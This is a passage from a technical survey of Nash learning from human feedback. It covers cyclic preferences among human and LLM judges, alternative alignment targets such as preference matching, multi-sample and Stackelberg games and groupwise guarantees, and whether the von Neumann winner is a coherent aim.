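If b is 1 for every response, this is a difference between two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses have pairs (a, b) spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next 70% of the time. If each response has enough pairs and their contributions are added, the model can represent any pattern of preferences.

Swapping the two responses flips the sign, which guarantees the antisymmetry that Smith consistency requires. The model also processes each response only once, so it doesn't need a separate run for every pair.

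Zhang and colleagues built four test sets from UltraFeedback in which preferences run in a loop through different criteria, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50% and 63% right. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a loop right. But the researchers created the cycles themselves, so the result shows that their model can learn cycles, not how common they are.

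The new model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Its accuracy was 82.3% against 74.9% when both models started from a 2-billion-parameter language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with 8 billion parameters. Each RewardBench item pairs one preferred response with one rejected response, so this gain can't come from cycles in the test.

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train Llama 3 8B with SPPO. With the smaller preference models, three iterations of training with the general model led to a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (45.6% against 42.1%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (36.1% against 40.0%). The pattern was the same with the larger preference models.

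Bakshi and colleagues fitted a version of the general preference model to human votes, representing each language model on Arena by a list of numbers. On held-out votes, neither it nor the other flexible models they tried reduced prediction error by more than about 0.02%. On pairs of language models missing from the training data, the flexible models did worse than plain scores. A correction with only six parameters, based on which language models are related, reduced the error by about 0.1%, mostly because it predicted ties better. If large majority cycles among these language models were common, the general preference model should have reduced the error more.

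### How often model judges contradict themselves

Most experiments with Nash methods used a language model as the judge, and several studies have measured how often such judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI judges to compare responses to AlpacaEval prompts within triples of models, showing each pair in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three newer judges on questions that need long answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama models on UltraFeedback.

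| Judge | Responses | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |

The rates from different studies aren't strictly comparable. Jahan and colleagues, for instance, treat a triple as untestable if the first two judgments already rule out a cycle, which raises their rates. All seven judges are also older models, and stronger ones now exist.

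Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance. On more than 96% of the prompts, at least one of its three verdicts depended on which response came first. GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent, but its rate of cycles rose from 4.0% to 8.5% when the three models being compared were about equally good. Self-play also compares responses of similar quality, so an equilibrium computed from such a judge partly reflects the judge's inconsistencies.

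### Where cycles come from

Preference cycles can come from disagreement between people, one person weighing several criteria, limited attention, or errors by the judge. These causes look alike in a table of win rates but need different remedies.

Disagreement can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent, as in the three-person example, but only if people hold at least three different rankings in suitable proportions. If they fall into two camps with opposite rankings, the majority always follows the larger camp and no cycle arises. Liu and colleagues report that if the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses are drawn at random, about 6% of draws produce a cycle.

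One person with several criteria can have cyclic preferences if the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair, as it did for the earlier judge of accuracy and length. Someone who gives accuracy and brevity the same weights in every comparison is in effect adding up a score, so their preferences can't be cyclic. Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles that imitate a judge whose criterion changes, but these cycles aren't evidence that people judge this way.

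Limited attention is Xing's proposed explanation for the Arena result. In this model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another are

η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the judge would find on careful reflection, β is the attention the judge gives to that difference, and η is the effect of anything else, such as format or order. Because β is at least zero, attention alone can weaken a preference but not reverse it. A majority cycle therefore also requires a nonzero η.

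Suppose that A, B and C have accuracy values of 2, 1 and 0, and polish values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Judges always notice polish. They notice accuracy when comparing A with B or B with C, but not when comparing A with C, perhaps because those two answers are hard to check against each other. Then A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts (8.1% against the 4.5% expected from noise), where checking an answer may take more effort, but chance could explain that difference. Bakshi and colleagues point out that if limited attention were the cause, votes should be less decisive between answers that are hard to tell apart, but votes between near-copies were more decisive. Voters did call more ties between near-copies (44% for versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated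 models).

Position bias is the simplest kind of judge error that creates cycles. If a judge always picks the first response it reads, and the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A, its choices form a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this cycle. But Xu and colleagues found cycles even on prompts where GPT-4 Turbo's three verdicts didn't depend on the order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

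Irrelevant style is another source of error. Tripathi and colleagues took responses that judges had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The judges then switched their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared responses in pairs, but in only about 9% when they scored each response separately. A constant preference for confident prose acts like a fixed bonus to a response's score, so it misleads the judge without producing a cycle. If the preference is stronger in some comparisons than in others, it can contribute to a cycle.

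### Models across prompts, responses to one prompt

The Arena studies compare whole models over many prompts, whereas NLHF compares responses to the same prompt. Pooling prompts can create a preference cycle even when no individual prompt has one. Suppose that one consistent judge ranks models A > B > C on mathematics, B > C > A on programming, and C > A > B on letters, and that these topics are equally common. Over all prompts, A beats B two to one, B beats C two to one, and C beats A two to one. Yet each prompt has a best answer, and a model that can adapt to the prompt should give it.

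Pooling can also hide cycles, because those that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out. Xu and colleagues found no majority cycle among 20 models once they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and both orders, although the same judge had produced cycles on individual prompts.

An experiment by Bakshi and colleagues shows how much pooling prompts can matter. Four language-model judges chose among three answers, to test whether the third answer changed the odds between the other two, which a single score per answer rules out. When the researchers pooled 200 prompts, replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a close relative of one of the models that wrote the other two shifted the log-odds between those two answers by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that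 includes zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

Arena votes can't show whether people's preferences among responses to one prompt are cyclic, because each prompt gets only one vote. Testing this would require many people to compare the same few responses, which should be good ones, such as samples from a well-trained model. To distinguish a 55% majority from an even split by two standard errors, researchers need about 400 votes on a pair. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so a single prompt would take about 18,000 votes, more than Xing analysed for all 32 models. Researchers would also have to confirm any cycle on new votes, since ten responses contain 120 triples and some will appear cyclic by chance.

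Finding the source of the cycles would require each person to judge all three pairs in a triple more than once and in both orders. A single round isn't enough, because someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with odds of two to one, two to one and four to one, will produce a cycle in 18% of triples by chance. A cycle that the same person repeats points to changing criteria or attention, while a majority cycle among people who each answer consistently points to disagreement between them.

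Response times could help identify limited attention. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so the times contained information about the size of the gap that the choices alone did not. The most useful number for NLHF would be the share of prompts on which no good response beats all the others, because the von Neumann winner has to mix responses only on those prompts.

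## 2025 and 2026: what the target leaves out, and proposed replacements

If 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the von Neumann winner always outputs A. Research from 2025 and 2026 examines what this means for the other 49% and proposes several targets to replace the von Neumann winner.

### When the same people always lose

Suppose a model gives answer A to each of 1,000 prompts, and each time 51% of people prefer A to the only alternative. If each person's preferences are independent across prompts, almost everyone gets the answer they prefer on 460 to 560 prompts. If the same 51% form the majority every time, they get the answer they prefer on all 1,000 prompts and the other 49% never do. NLHF treats the two cases alike because the win rates are the same in both.

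The claim that NLHF preserves diversity relies on a narrow meaning of the word. Liu and colleagues, and later Shi and colleagues, call preferences diverse when no response beats every other. A 51–49 split between two answers isn't diverse in this sense, although people could hardly disagree more. What the equilibrium does depends on the preferences and on the KL penalty:

| Penalty | Preferences | What the equilibrium policy gives |
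|---|---|---|
| None | One response beats every other | Only that response |
| None | No response beats every other, and no pair is tied | A mixture of at least three responses |
| Some | Any | Every response that the reference policy can give |

The penalty preserves some variety, but the amount has little to do with how many people want each answer. With two answers, a reference policy that gives them equal probability, and the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, a 51% majority gets its answer 78% of the time and a 60% majority gets it 99.9996% of the time.

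When Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences without ties, NLHF and RLHF without a penalty both produce only the top-scoring response. So NLHF preserves variety better than RLHF only when such scores don't fit the preferences, and mainly when majority preferences among good responses form cycles.

### Matching the split of opinion

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called preference matching. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r, the policy should be

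π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / (the sum of exp(r(y′)) over all responses y′).

When 51% of people prefer A to B, this policy answers A 51% of the time. If people prefer A to B and B to C by two to one, and A to C by four to one, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. NLHF always answers A in both cases.

Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could make such a policy the equilibrium. In their games, a player who gives response y against a different response y′ receives f(π*(y)/π*(y′)), and a player who matches the opponent's response receives a constant C. They used ratios because, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing two responses reveals only the ratio of their target probabilities. The function f must be smooth, and f and C must stay the same for every target policy π* and any number of responses. They proved that no such payoff makes every target with positive probabilities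 the only equilibrium policy of its game, so no smooth transformation of the win rates achieves preference matching.

The number of responses is what gets in the way. If π* is the only equilibrium policy and uses every response, it must earn the same average payoff t against every opposing response y′:

C · π*(y′) + the sum of π*(y) · f(π*(y)/π*(y′)) over all other responses y = t.

For this to hold for every target, f must have the form f(x) = a + b · log(x) + c/x. The logarithm contributes −b · log π*(y′), which nothing else can cancel, so b must be zero. The remaining terms vary with y′ only through

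(C − a + c · (n − 1)) · π*(y′),

where n is the number of responses. The bracket is zero for every n only if c is zero and C equals a. But then every payoff is the same, and every policy is an equilibrium.

A payoff that may depend on n can do the job. Setting a = 0, c = −1 and C = n − 1 gives these payoffs for the example with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7:

| | against A | against B | against C |
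|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −1/2 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 2 |

The target policy averages exactly zero against each column. But with a thousand responses, each diagonal entry would have to be 999, and nobody can count the responses a language model might give.

The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. With the log-odds of winning as the payoff, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium under the Bradley-Terry model is proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the matching policy. Xiao and colleagues also achieved matching by modifying the RLHF objective. So the theorem rules out achieving matching by changing the payoff alone, but developers can still achieve it by other means.

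It is less clear whether they should, because preference matching is sensitive to duplicate responses. In the 51–49 example, adding an exact copy of B to the possible responses raises the total probability of B's answer from 49% to 66%, although most people still prefer A. Language models can phrase any answer in a huge number of ways, so the answer with the most phrasings would gain the most. Preference matching also requires the model to reproduce people's mistakes. If 90% of people prefer a correct answer and 10% mistakenly prefer a wrong one, the model should give the wrong one 10% of the time.

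### Sharing probability by population

Population-proportional alignment bases each answer's probability on how many people favor it instead of on scores. In its simplest form, the probability equals the share of people who like that answer best, as under random dictatorship. Adding exact copies of an answer then doesn't change its total probability, because the copies split the same supporters.

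Pairwise win rates don't determine how many people like each response best. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second.

Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed win rates. Sampling from the resulting policies preserves disagreement over repeated use. But the fit isn't unique. Two reward models, one for each ranking in the first population, would reproduce the second population's win rates exactly and still leave out everyone whose favourite is B. A proportional guarantee therefore needs richer data, such as several comparisons from the same person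 or choices among three responses. The method also satisfies fewer people on average than majority rule, as random dictatorship does.

### Copies and near-copies

An exact copy of B does exactly as well as B against everything else, so it can only share B's probability, as composition consistency requires. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the equilibrium, no matter how close it is to B.

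For example, suppose 50.5% of people prefer A to B, so the von Neumann winner always answers A. A developer adds B′, a light rewording of B that 51% prefer to B and 50.5% prefer to A. B′ now beats both A and B, so the von Neumann winner always answers B′, even though the rewording raised B's win rate against A by only one percentage point.

The switch is defensible because a majority does prefer B′, but an error of one point in the preference model would also cause it, and people's preferences between two phrasings are probably no more stable than that. How close a copy must be to do no harm depends on how near the responses are to a tie. If the original game has a single equilibrium policy, adding a close enough copy barely changes the combined probability of the response and its copy, but no degree of closeness is safe for every set of responses.

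Reward fitting is sensitive even to exact copies, but Procaccia and colleagues offer a remedy. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearest to it, so near-copies split one weight. They proved that adding a near-copy then changes the fitted scores only slightly, provided that preferences vary smoothly across the space. The developer must choose a measure of how similar two texts are, and the result depends on that choice.

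### Letting the user choose

If a model can offer several responses and let the user pick one, it doesn't have to settle a disagreement. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that draws k responses independently from its policy. A rival gives one response, and the model wins if the user likes at least one of its k responses as much as the rival's. They ask what win rate the model can guarantee against every rival.

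With NLHF, extra samples may add nothing. If slightly more than half of people prefer A to B, the NLHF policy always answers A, so all k samples are identical, and everyone who prefers B still chooses a rival that answers B. In the 51–49 example, the model wins 51% of the time whether it draws one sample or a hundred. A closer split can bring the win rate arbitrarily close to 1/2, so NLHF can't guarantee a win rate meaningfully above 1/2 for any k.

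A policy that picks evenly among all possible responses eventually solves this problem, but it needs about as many samples as there are responses before it wins reliably. Cai and Zheng found a better policy by changing the game. In their game, each of k + 1 players submits one response. A random user compares them, and a player scores only if the user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others.

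The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy π*. The k + 1 players are then interchangeable and at most one of them can win, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another response, so any rival facing k samples from π* also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The k samples therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 2/3 for two samples, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

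No method can guarantee more, because if all k + 1 responses are equally good and chance decides which one a user likes best, each is the favourite equally often.

The game preserves variety because a player gains nothing by submitting a response that someone else has also submitted. The majority's favourite appeals to more users, but other players are likely to offer it too. A minority's favourite appeals to fewer users and faces less competition. With two answers, the probabilities settle where the two considerations balance. If a share s of people prefer A, a player who answers A scores only when every other player answers B and the user prefers A. Setting the chance of this equal to the corresponding chance for B gives

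π*(A) / π*(B) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/k).

For a population that prefers A by 80% to 20%, the results are:

| Samples k | Guarantee for any preferences | π*(A) | Win rate of π* against its best rival | Win rate of NLHF against its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 91.1% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 59% | 97.6% | 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 54% | 99.9% | 80% |

As k grows, the policy moves towards an even split because one copy of A is enough to satisfy everyone who wants it.

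The protection for small minorities depends on how the game treats ties. If identical responses split the win evenly, as in ordinary NLHF, always answering A is an equilibrium whenever the minority is no larger than 1/(k + 1), because a player who switched to B would win no more often. The guarantee itself is that any response that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of people has some chance of appearing.

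A model trained for several samples does worse when the user sees only one. In the 80–20 example, the policy for four samples gives the majority's answer 59% of the time, and a rival that always answers A beats a single draw from it 62% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy built for k samples wins at least ℓ/(k + 1) of the time when it draws only ℓ.

Training is also harder, because the theory behind two-player self-play doesn't cover games with three or more players. Cai and Zheng show that self-play still reaches the guarantee on average, but the developer has to store every policy from training. They also give a two-player version in which one side draws k samples and the other draws one. A single model can play both sides, and COMAL's moving reference policy makes the last policy converge, with the same limits as in ordinary NLHF. If the rival may draw ℓ independent samples,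 the guarantee becomes k/(k + ℓ), so nine samples beat three at least 75% of the time.

Cai and Zheng ran no experiments on language models, so all of this is only theory so far. They acknowledge that users may not want to read many responses and that an automatic selector would make mistakes. Training would also require more data than pairwise win rates. In the two populations from the previous example, every pair splits 50–50, but B never wins a three-way choice in one population and wins a third of the time in the other. The framework also assumes that each user can pick a favourite from any set, so it covers cycles caused by disagreement between users but not cycles in one person's preferences.

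### What the other proposals aim at

Other proposals change the set of opponents, the order of play or the people whose preferences count. The 51–49 example shows how far each departs from the von Neumann winner when there is no KL penalty:

| Aim | Answers when 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B |
|---|---|
| No rival wins more than half the time (von Neumann winner) | Always A |
| Each answer's probability equals its share of supporters | A 51% of the time, B 49% |
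| No single response beats k samples too often | With four samples, both A and B appear in about 7 sets out of 8 |
| Highest average win rate against several opponents | Always A |
| A first response that is hard to beat, then the best reply to it | A, then A again |
| No group prefers a fixed alternative to what its members get | A for one side and B for the other, if the groups reveal who is who |

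In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues train each policy against a population of opponents, with a KL penalty towards a reference model. They argue that training against a single opponent can't capture the full complexity of real preferences, and report that their method consistently outperforms earlier NLHF methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

This game resembles Cai and Zheng's, but the payoff is the average win rate against individual opponents instead of the probability of beating all of them at once. Cai and Zheng observe that the NLHF policy is therefore still an equilibrium when all players are alike. If every opponent uses the NLHF policy, the average win rate equals the win rate against that policy, which no player can raise above one half. Adding players therefore doesn't change the target, and drawing more samples from the resulting policy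 has the same limit as before.

In practice the opponents can be different models, and Cai and Zheng accept that training with varied opponents gave better results than NLHF. But then the players are no longer alike, so the training doesn't solve the original game. The benefit may come from a more varied training signal, which requires running extra opponents. The benchmark results support the training method but are little help in judging whether a multiplayer equilibrium is a better aim.

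### One policy commits, the other replies

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) applies this idea to alignment. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to give one that people prefer. Because the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader can't gain by randomising. Without a penalty, the Leader's best choice is the response whose worst win rate is highest.

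In the cycle where judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.6 and C to A with 0.8, the worst win rates are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. The Leader therefore chooses C, and the Follower replies with B. The von Neumann winner instead mixes all three and gives B most often.

A user who doesn't like the first reply can ask again, and each new reply beats the one before. In an even cycle of three responses, a user's favourite appears within two replies 67% of the time and always within three, compared with 56% and 70% for independent draws from the NLHF policy. But this advantage depends on the cycle. If A beats every other response, the Leader gives A and the Follower can do no better than repeat it, so a 49% minority that prefers another response gains nothing by asking again.

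Pásztor and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to play both Leader and Follower, using a preference model fitted to human ratings, and used the same preference model to compare the results. The Leader's responses beat those of a model trained by Nash-MD-PG 50.3% of the time, and the Follower's revisions of the Leader's responses beat them 59.4% of the time. Asking the Nash-MD-PG model to improve its own responses didn't help, so the gain came from training for revision.

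The result also bears on whether Nash training reaches its target. The Leader and Follower together form a single policy, which answered each prompt without access to the Nash-MD-PG model's response. The Nash-MD-PG model lost to this policy 59.4% of the time, so it is far from the von Neumann winner under that preference model. It was a small model trained for only 1,000 steps, and larger runs may come closer.

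The researchers also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the starting model scored 67.5%, the Leader 71.7% and the Follower 61.9%. The Follower's responses thus had a higher win rate but followed instructions less reliably, and each revision requires generating a second response. The training method's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

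### Different answers for different groups

The proposals so far give everyone the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* instead describes groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), a method that uses information about the user. It is designed so that no group named in advance would, on average, prefer responses drawn from a fixed lottery to the ones its members receive.

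Solving a separate game for each group fails when a user belongs to several groups but can receive only one policy. Splitting people by every combination of memberships would avoid the conflict, but 20 groups could produce a million combinations, each with little data. GLHF keeps one lottery and one weight per group. A user's response comes from a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries, and each comparison updates only those groups. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. This number is also inversely proportional to a group's size, so a group with 1% of users needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does.

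With enough data, GLHF gives every group the distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the population as a whole. Unlike a single policy for everyone, it can do this without lowering the overall average, because it can give A to people who want A and B to people who want B. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning the group loses almost nothing.

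The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person in training and kept every policy close to an even lottery. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the average rating from the group's best fixed lottery by the average rating its members got, so a lower ratio is better. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.08 for GLHF, 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Compared with random serving, NLHF raised the average rating for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

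In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 types of user rating six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst group's ratio was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random answers. The ratio for random answers was highest partly because two of the six answers were wrong, and random choice protects minorities only when most of the options are acceptable.

Both studies used a handful of fixed responses, and neither trained a language model. The researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at a sample of the ratings, partly to include groups whose tastes differ from the average. A developer would have to decide which groups count and know which of them each user belongs to, both in training and in use. Anyone whose tastes differ from those of their listed groups remains in the position of the 49%.

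## Is the von Neumann winner a coherent aim?

People who lose every vote have one reason to doubt the von Neumann winner as a target. A more basic doubt is whether NLHF has a single target at all. Researchers describe it as seeking several things, which can lead to different policies:

- a high win rate against the current opponent, which each training update improves;
- the regularised equilibrium, which the KL penalty puts in place of the von Neumann winner;
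- the von Neumann winner of the learned preference model;
- the von Neumann winner of the people whose judgments that model predicts.

The earlier cycle, in which judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.6 and C to A with 0.8, shows how far apart these can be:

| Aim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest win rate against an opponent that always answers C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regularised equilibrium with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.437 |
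| Von Neumann winner of a preference model that puts B's win rate against C at 49% instead of 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Von Neumann winner of the judges | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Only the von Neumann winner of people's own preferences is a serious candidate for what alignment should mean. Developers can reach it only through a preference model, but the damage from the model's errors is limited. If the model is wrong by at most ε on every pair, its von Neumann winner has a true win rate of at least 1/2 − ε against any rival, because the model puts that rate at 1/2 or more. In the table, an 11-point error leads to a policy that always answers C and wins 40% of the time against B. A small error can therefore change the policy completely while reducing its win rate only a little. However, the limit depends on the largest error on any pair, and training can steer the policy towards responses that the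 model overrates.

### One fixed quantity

The win rate against the current opponent can't serve as an objective, because raising it can make a policy easier to beat. Suppose training starts from a policy that always answers C, and each step moves all the way to the best reply to the previous policy:

| Policy | Win rate against its predecessor | Lowest win rate against any rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | – | 40% |
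| Always B | 60% | 30% |
| Always A | 70% | 20% |
| Always C | 80% | 40% |

After three winning steps, training is back where it began. The right-hand column, by contrast, doesn't depend on the training history. It is the worst-case win rate,

f(π) = min over y′ of P(π ≻ y′).

The von Neumann winner has the highest possible value, one half, so it maximises a fixed quantity.

A mixture of responses can score higher on that quantity than any single response, so the quantity is not an average of scores for single responses. The best single response, C, gets 0.4, while an even mixture of the three responses gets 0.433 and the von Neumann winner gets 0.5. Mixing helps because the responses are weak against different rivals, so each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Mathematically, f is concave, meaning that the value of a mixture of two policies is at least as high as the average of their values.

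NLHF therefore maximises a reward if any fixed function of the whole policy counts as one, but not if a reward has to be a score for each response. With a KL penalty, the second claim fails in one respect. The regularised equilibrium satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ), which is exactly the policy RLHF would produce if β equalled τ and each response's score were its win rate against the equilibrium. However, one has to know the equilibrium before one can write down those scores.

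This sense of "coherent" is also too easy to satisfy. Under a KL penalty, any policy that can produce the same responses as the reference policy is optimal for some set of scores, namely τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that many kinds of behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. Judging whether the von Neumann winner is a sensible choice requires looking at the preferences it is computed from.

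### Money pumps

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that they make a person exploitable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. The candidate holds contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate prefers each new contract to the one before it, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

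A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance would stop after the first trade, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if they refuse again, they choose between C and keeping A for free. They would choose C at the last step. Knowing this, they would accept B at the second step, because they prefer B to C. They therefore pay the fee at the first step, because they prefer A to B even with the fee. Even with foresight, they pay to keep A when they could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

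Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited and that this would make them irrational. One way to avoid exploitation is to make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson rejects this solution on the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think recent work strongly challenges this principle, but that work defends people who cannot rank some of their options, which is different from having cyclic preferences.

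In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) give a reply that suits NLHF better. The money pump works because the exploiter never offers all the options at once. Someone who could choose among A, B, C and every mixture of them would pick the mixture they like best and would not trade it for any later offer.

An AI company could run into the pump in practice if it replaces its model whenever a newly trained one wins most comparisons. If it started with a model that always answers C, it could pay for the three training runs in the table above and end up with the same model. If it had deployed the von Neumann winner instead, no challenger would have won more than half the comparisons. But the von Neumann winner only ties with a model that always answers A, so a company that accepts a replacement on a tie could still enter the cycle.

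### A utility for pairs

Cyclic preferences can have a utility function of a different kind. Ordinary expected utility theory gives each lottery p a number u(p). In a theory that Fishburn published in 1982, the number φ(p, q) belongs to a pair of lotteries, and a person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is above zero. The function must satisfy two conditions:

- φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p);
- φ(p, q) = the sum of p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b) over all pairs of options a, b.

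Such a function is skew-symmetric and bilinear. If φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), the theory reduces to expected utility. The margin matrix also satisfies both conditions, so a majority with cyclic preferences has a utility function in Fishburn's sense. The von Neumann winner is a lottery to which the majority prefers no other.

Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences have such a function exactly when they meet three requirements. First, small changes to the lotteries must not reverse a strict preference. Second, someone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third must also prefer any mixture of the two to the third. Third, preferences must satisfy a technical symmetry condition, which Fishburn explained as meaning that a lottery p is better than a lottery q to the same degree that q is worse than p.

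This list omits transitivity and the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. In the example, 70% of judges prefer A to B, but the toss between A and C beats the toss between B and C only 45% of the time. The reversal happens because the coins are separate, as draws are in NLHF, so A is sometimes compared with C, which most judges prefer. If one coin decided both tosses, both would produce C at the same time, and only the comparison between A and B would matter. People also violate independence in experiments, which makes Fishburn's theory a better description of how they choose but doesn't show that they choose well.

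A stronger argument applies to groups. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when a group's preferences must be transitive, only a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity, which two earlier economists called "probably the least defensible" of Arrow's conditions, and let the group choose lotteries. They find that exactly one rule then respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant options and counts everyone equally. This rule adds up individual preferences pair by pair and puts the maximal lottery first.

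However, Brandl and Brandt show that, if people may rank the options in any way, such a rule exists only if each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the option they rank higher. Someone who ranks A first, B second and C third must then prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to the certainty of B, however bad C is. This assumption may be harmless when the options are lunch venues, but it is hard to accept when C is an answer that could injure someone.

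### Adding and removing options

Coherence can also mean that choices from different menus fit together. Economists use two tests of this. The contraction test requires that someone who chooses a lottery from a large menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The expansion test requires that someone who chooses the same lottery from two menus choose it again when the menus merge. Brandl and Brandt prove that a person passes both tests exactly when they always choose the best lotteries according to some preference, not necessarily transitive, that meets the first two requirements above.

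The von Neumann winner satisfies both rules. For example, Brandt notes that it stays the same when a developer removes a response it never uses. Reward fitting fails the contraction test in the five-person example, where it picks B from A, B and C but picks A when only A and B are available. In the A, B, C cycle, removing C changes the von Neumann winner from a mixture to always answering A, but this breaks neither rule because the original mixture includes C and is no longer available.

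The von Neumann winner fails a stricter test of consistency. Suppose the menu contains only the von Neumann winner, the policy that always answers A, and mixtures of the two. All of these tie, so the group has no reason to prefer one to another. When the other policies return to the menu, only the von Neumann winner is unbeaten. Someone with transitive preferences would never treat two options as equally good on one menu and then reject just one of them on a larger menu. The von Neumann winner is therefore consistent in a weaker sense than a policy that maximises a score.

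### After the draw

Users see a single response drawn from the policy, and in a cycle, a majority would prefer some other response whichever one is drawn. The size of that majority depends on the policy. In the A, B, C example, an average of 68% of judges would prefer the strongest rival to the response drawn from the von Neumann winner, compared with 60% if the policy always answers C. A developer who wants to minimise regret after the draw should therefore not use the von Neumann winner.

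The usual reply is that the lottery is fair before the draw. In the three-person cycle, any fixed answer gives one person their favourite and another their least favourite, while the even mixture gives all three the same chance of either outcome.

Being unbeaten on average makes the lottery stable, but not necessarily fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. The three people in that example have equal claims and get equal chances, but such symmetry is unusual. A 49% minority that faces a 51% majority gets no chance, and the comparisons don't record whether someone has a stronger claim because a bad answer would hurt them more.

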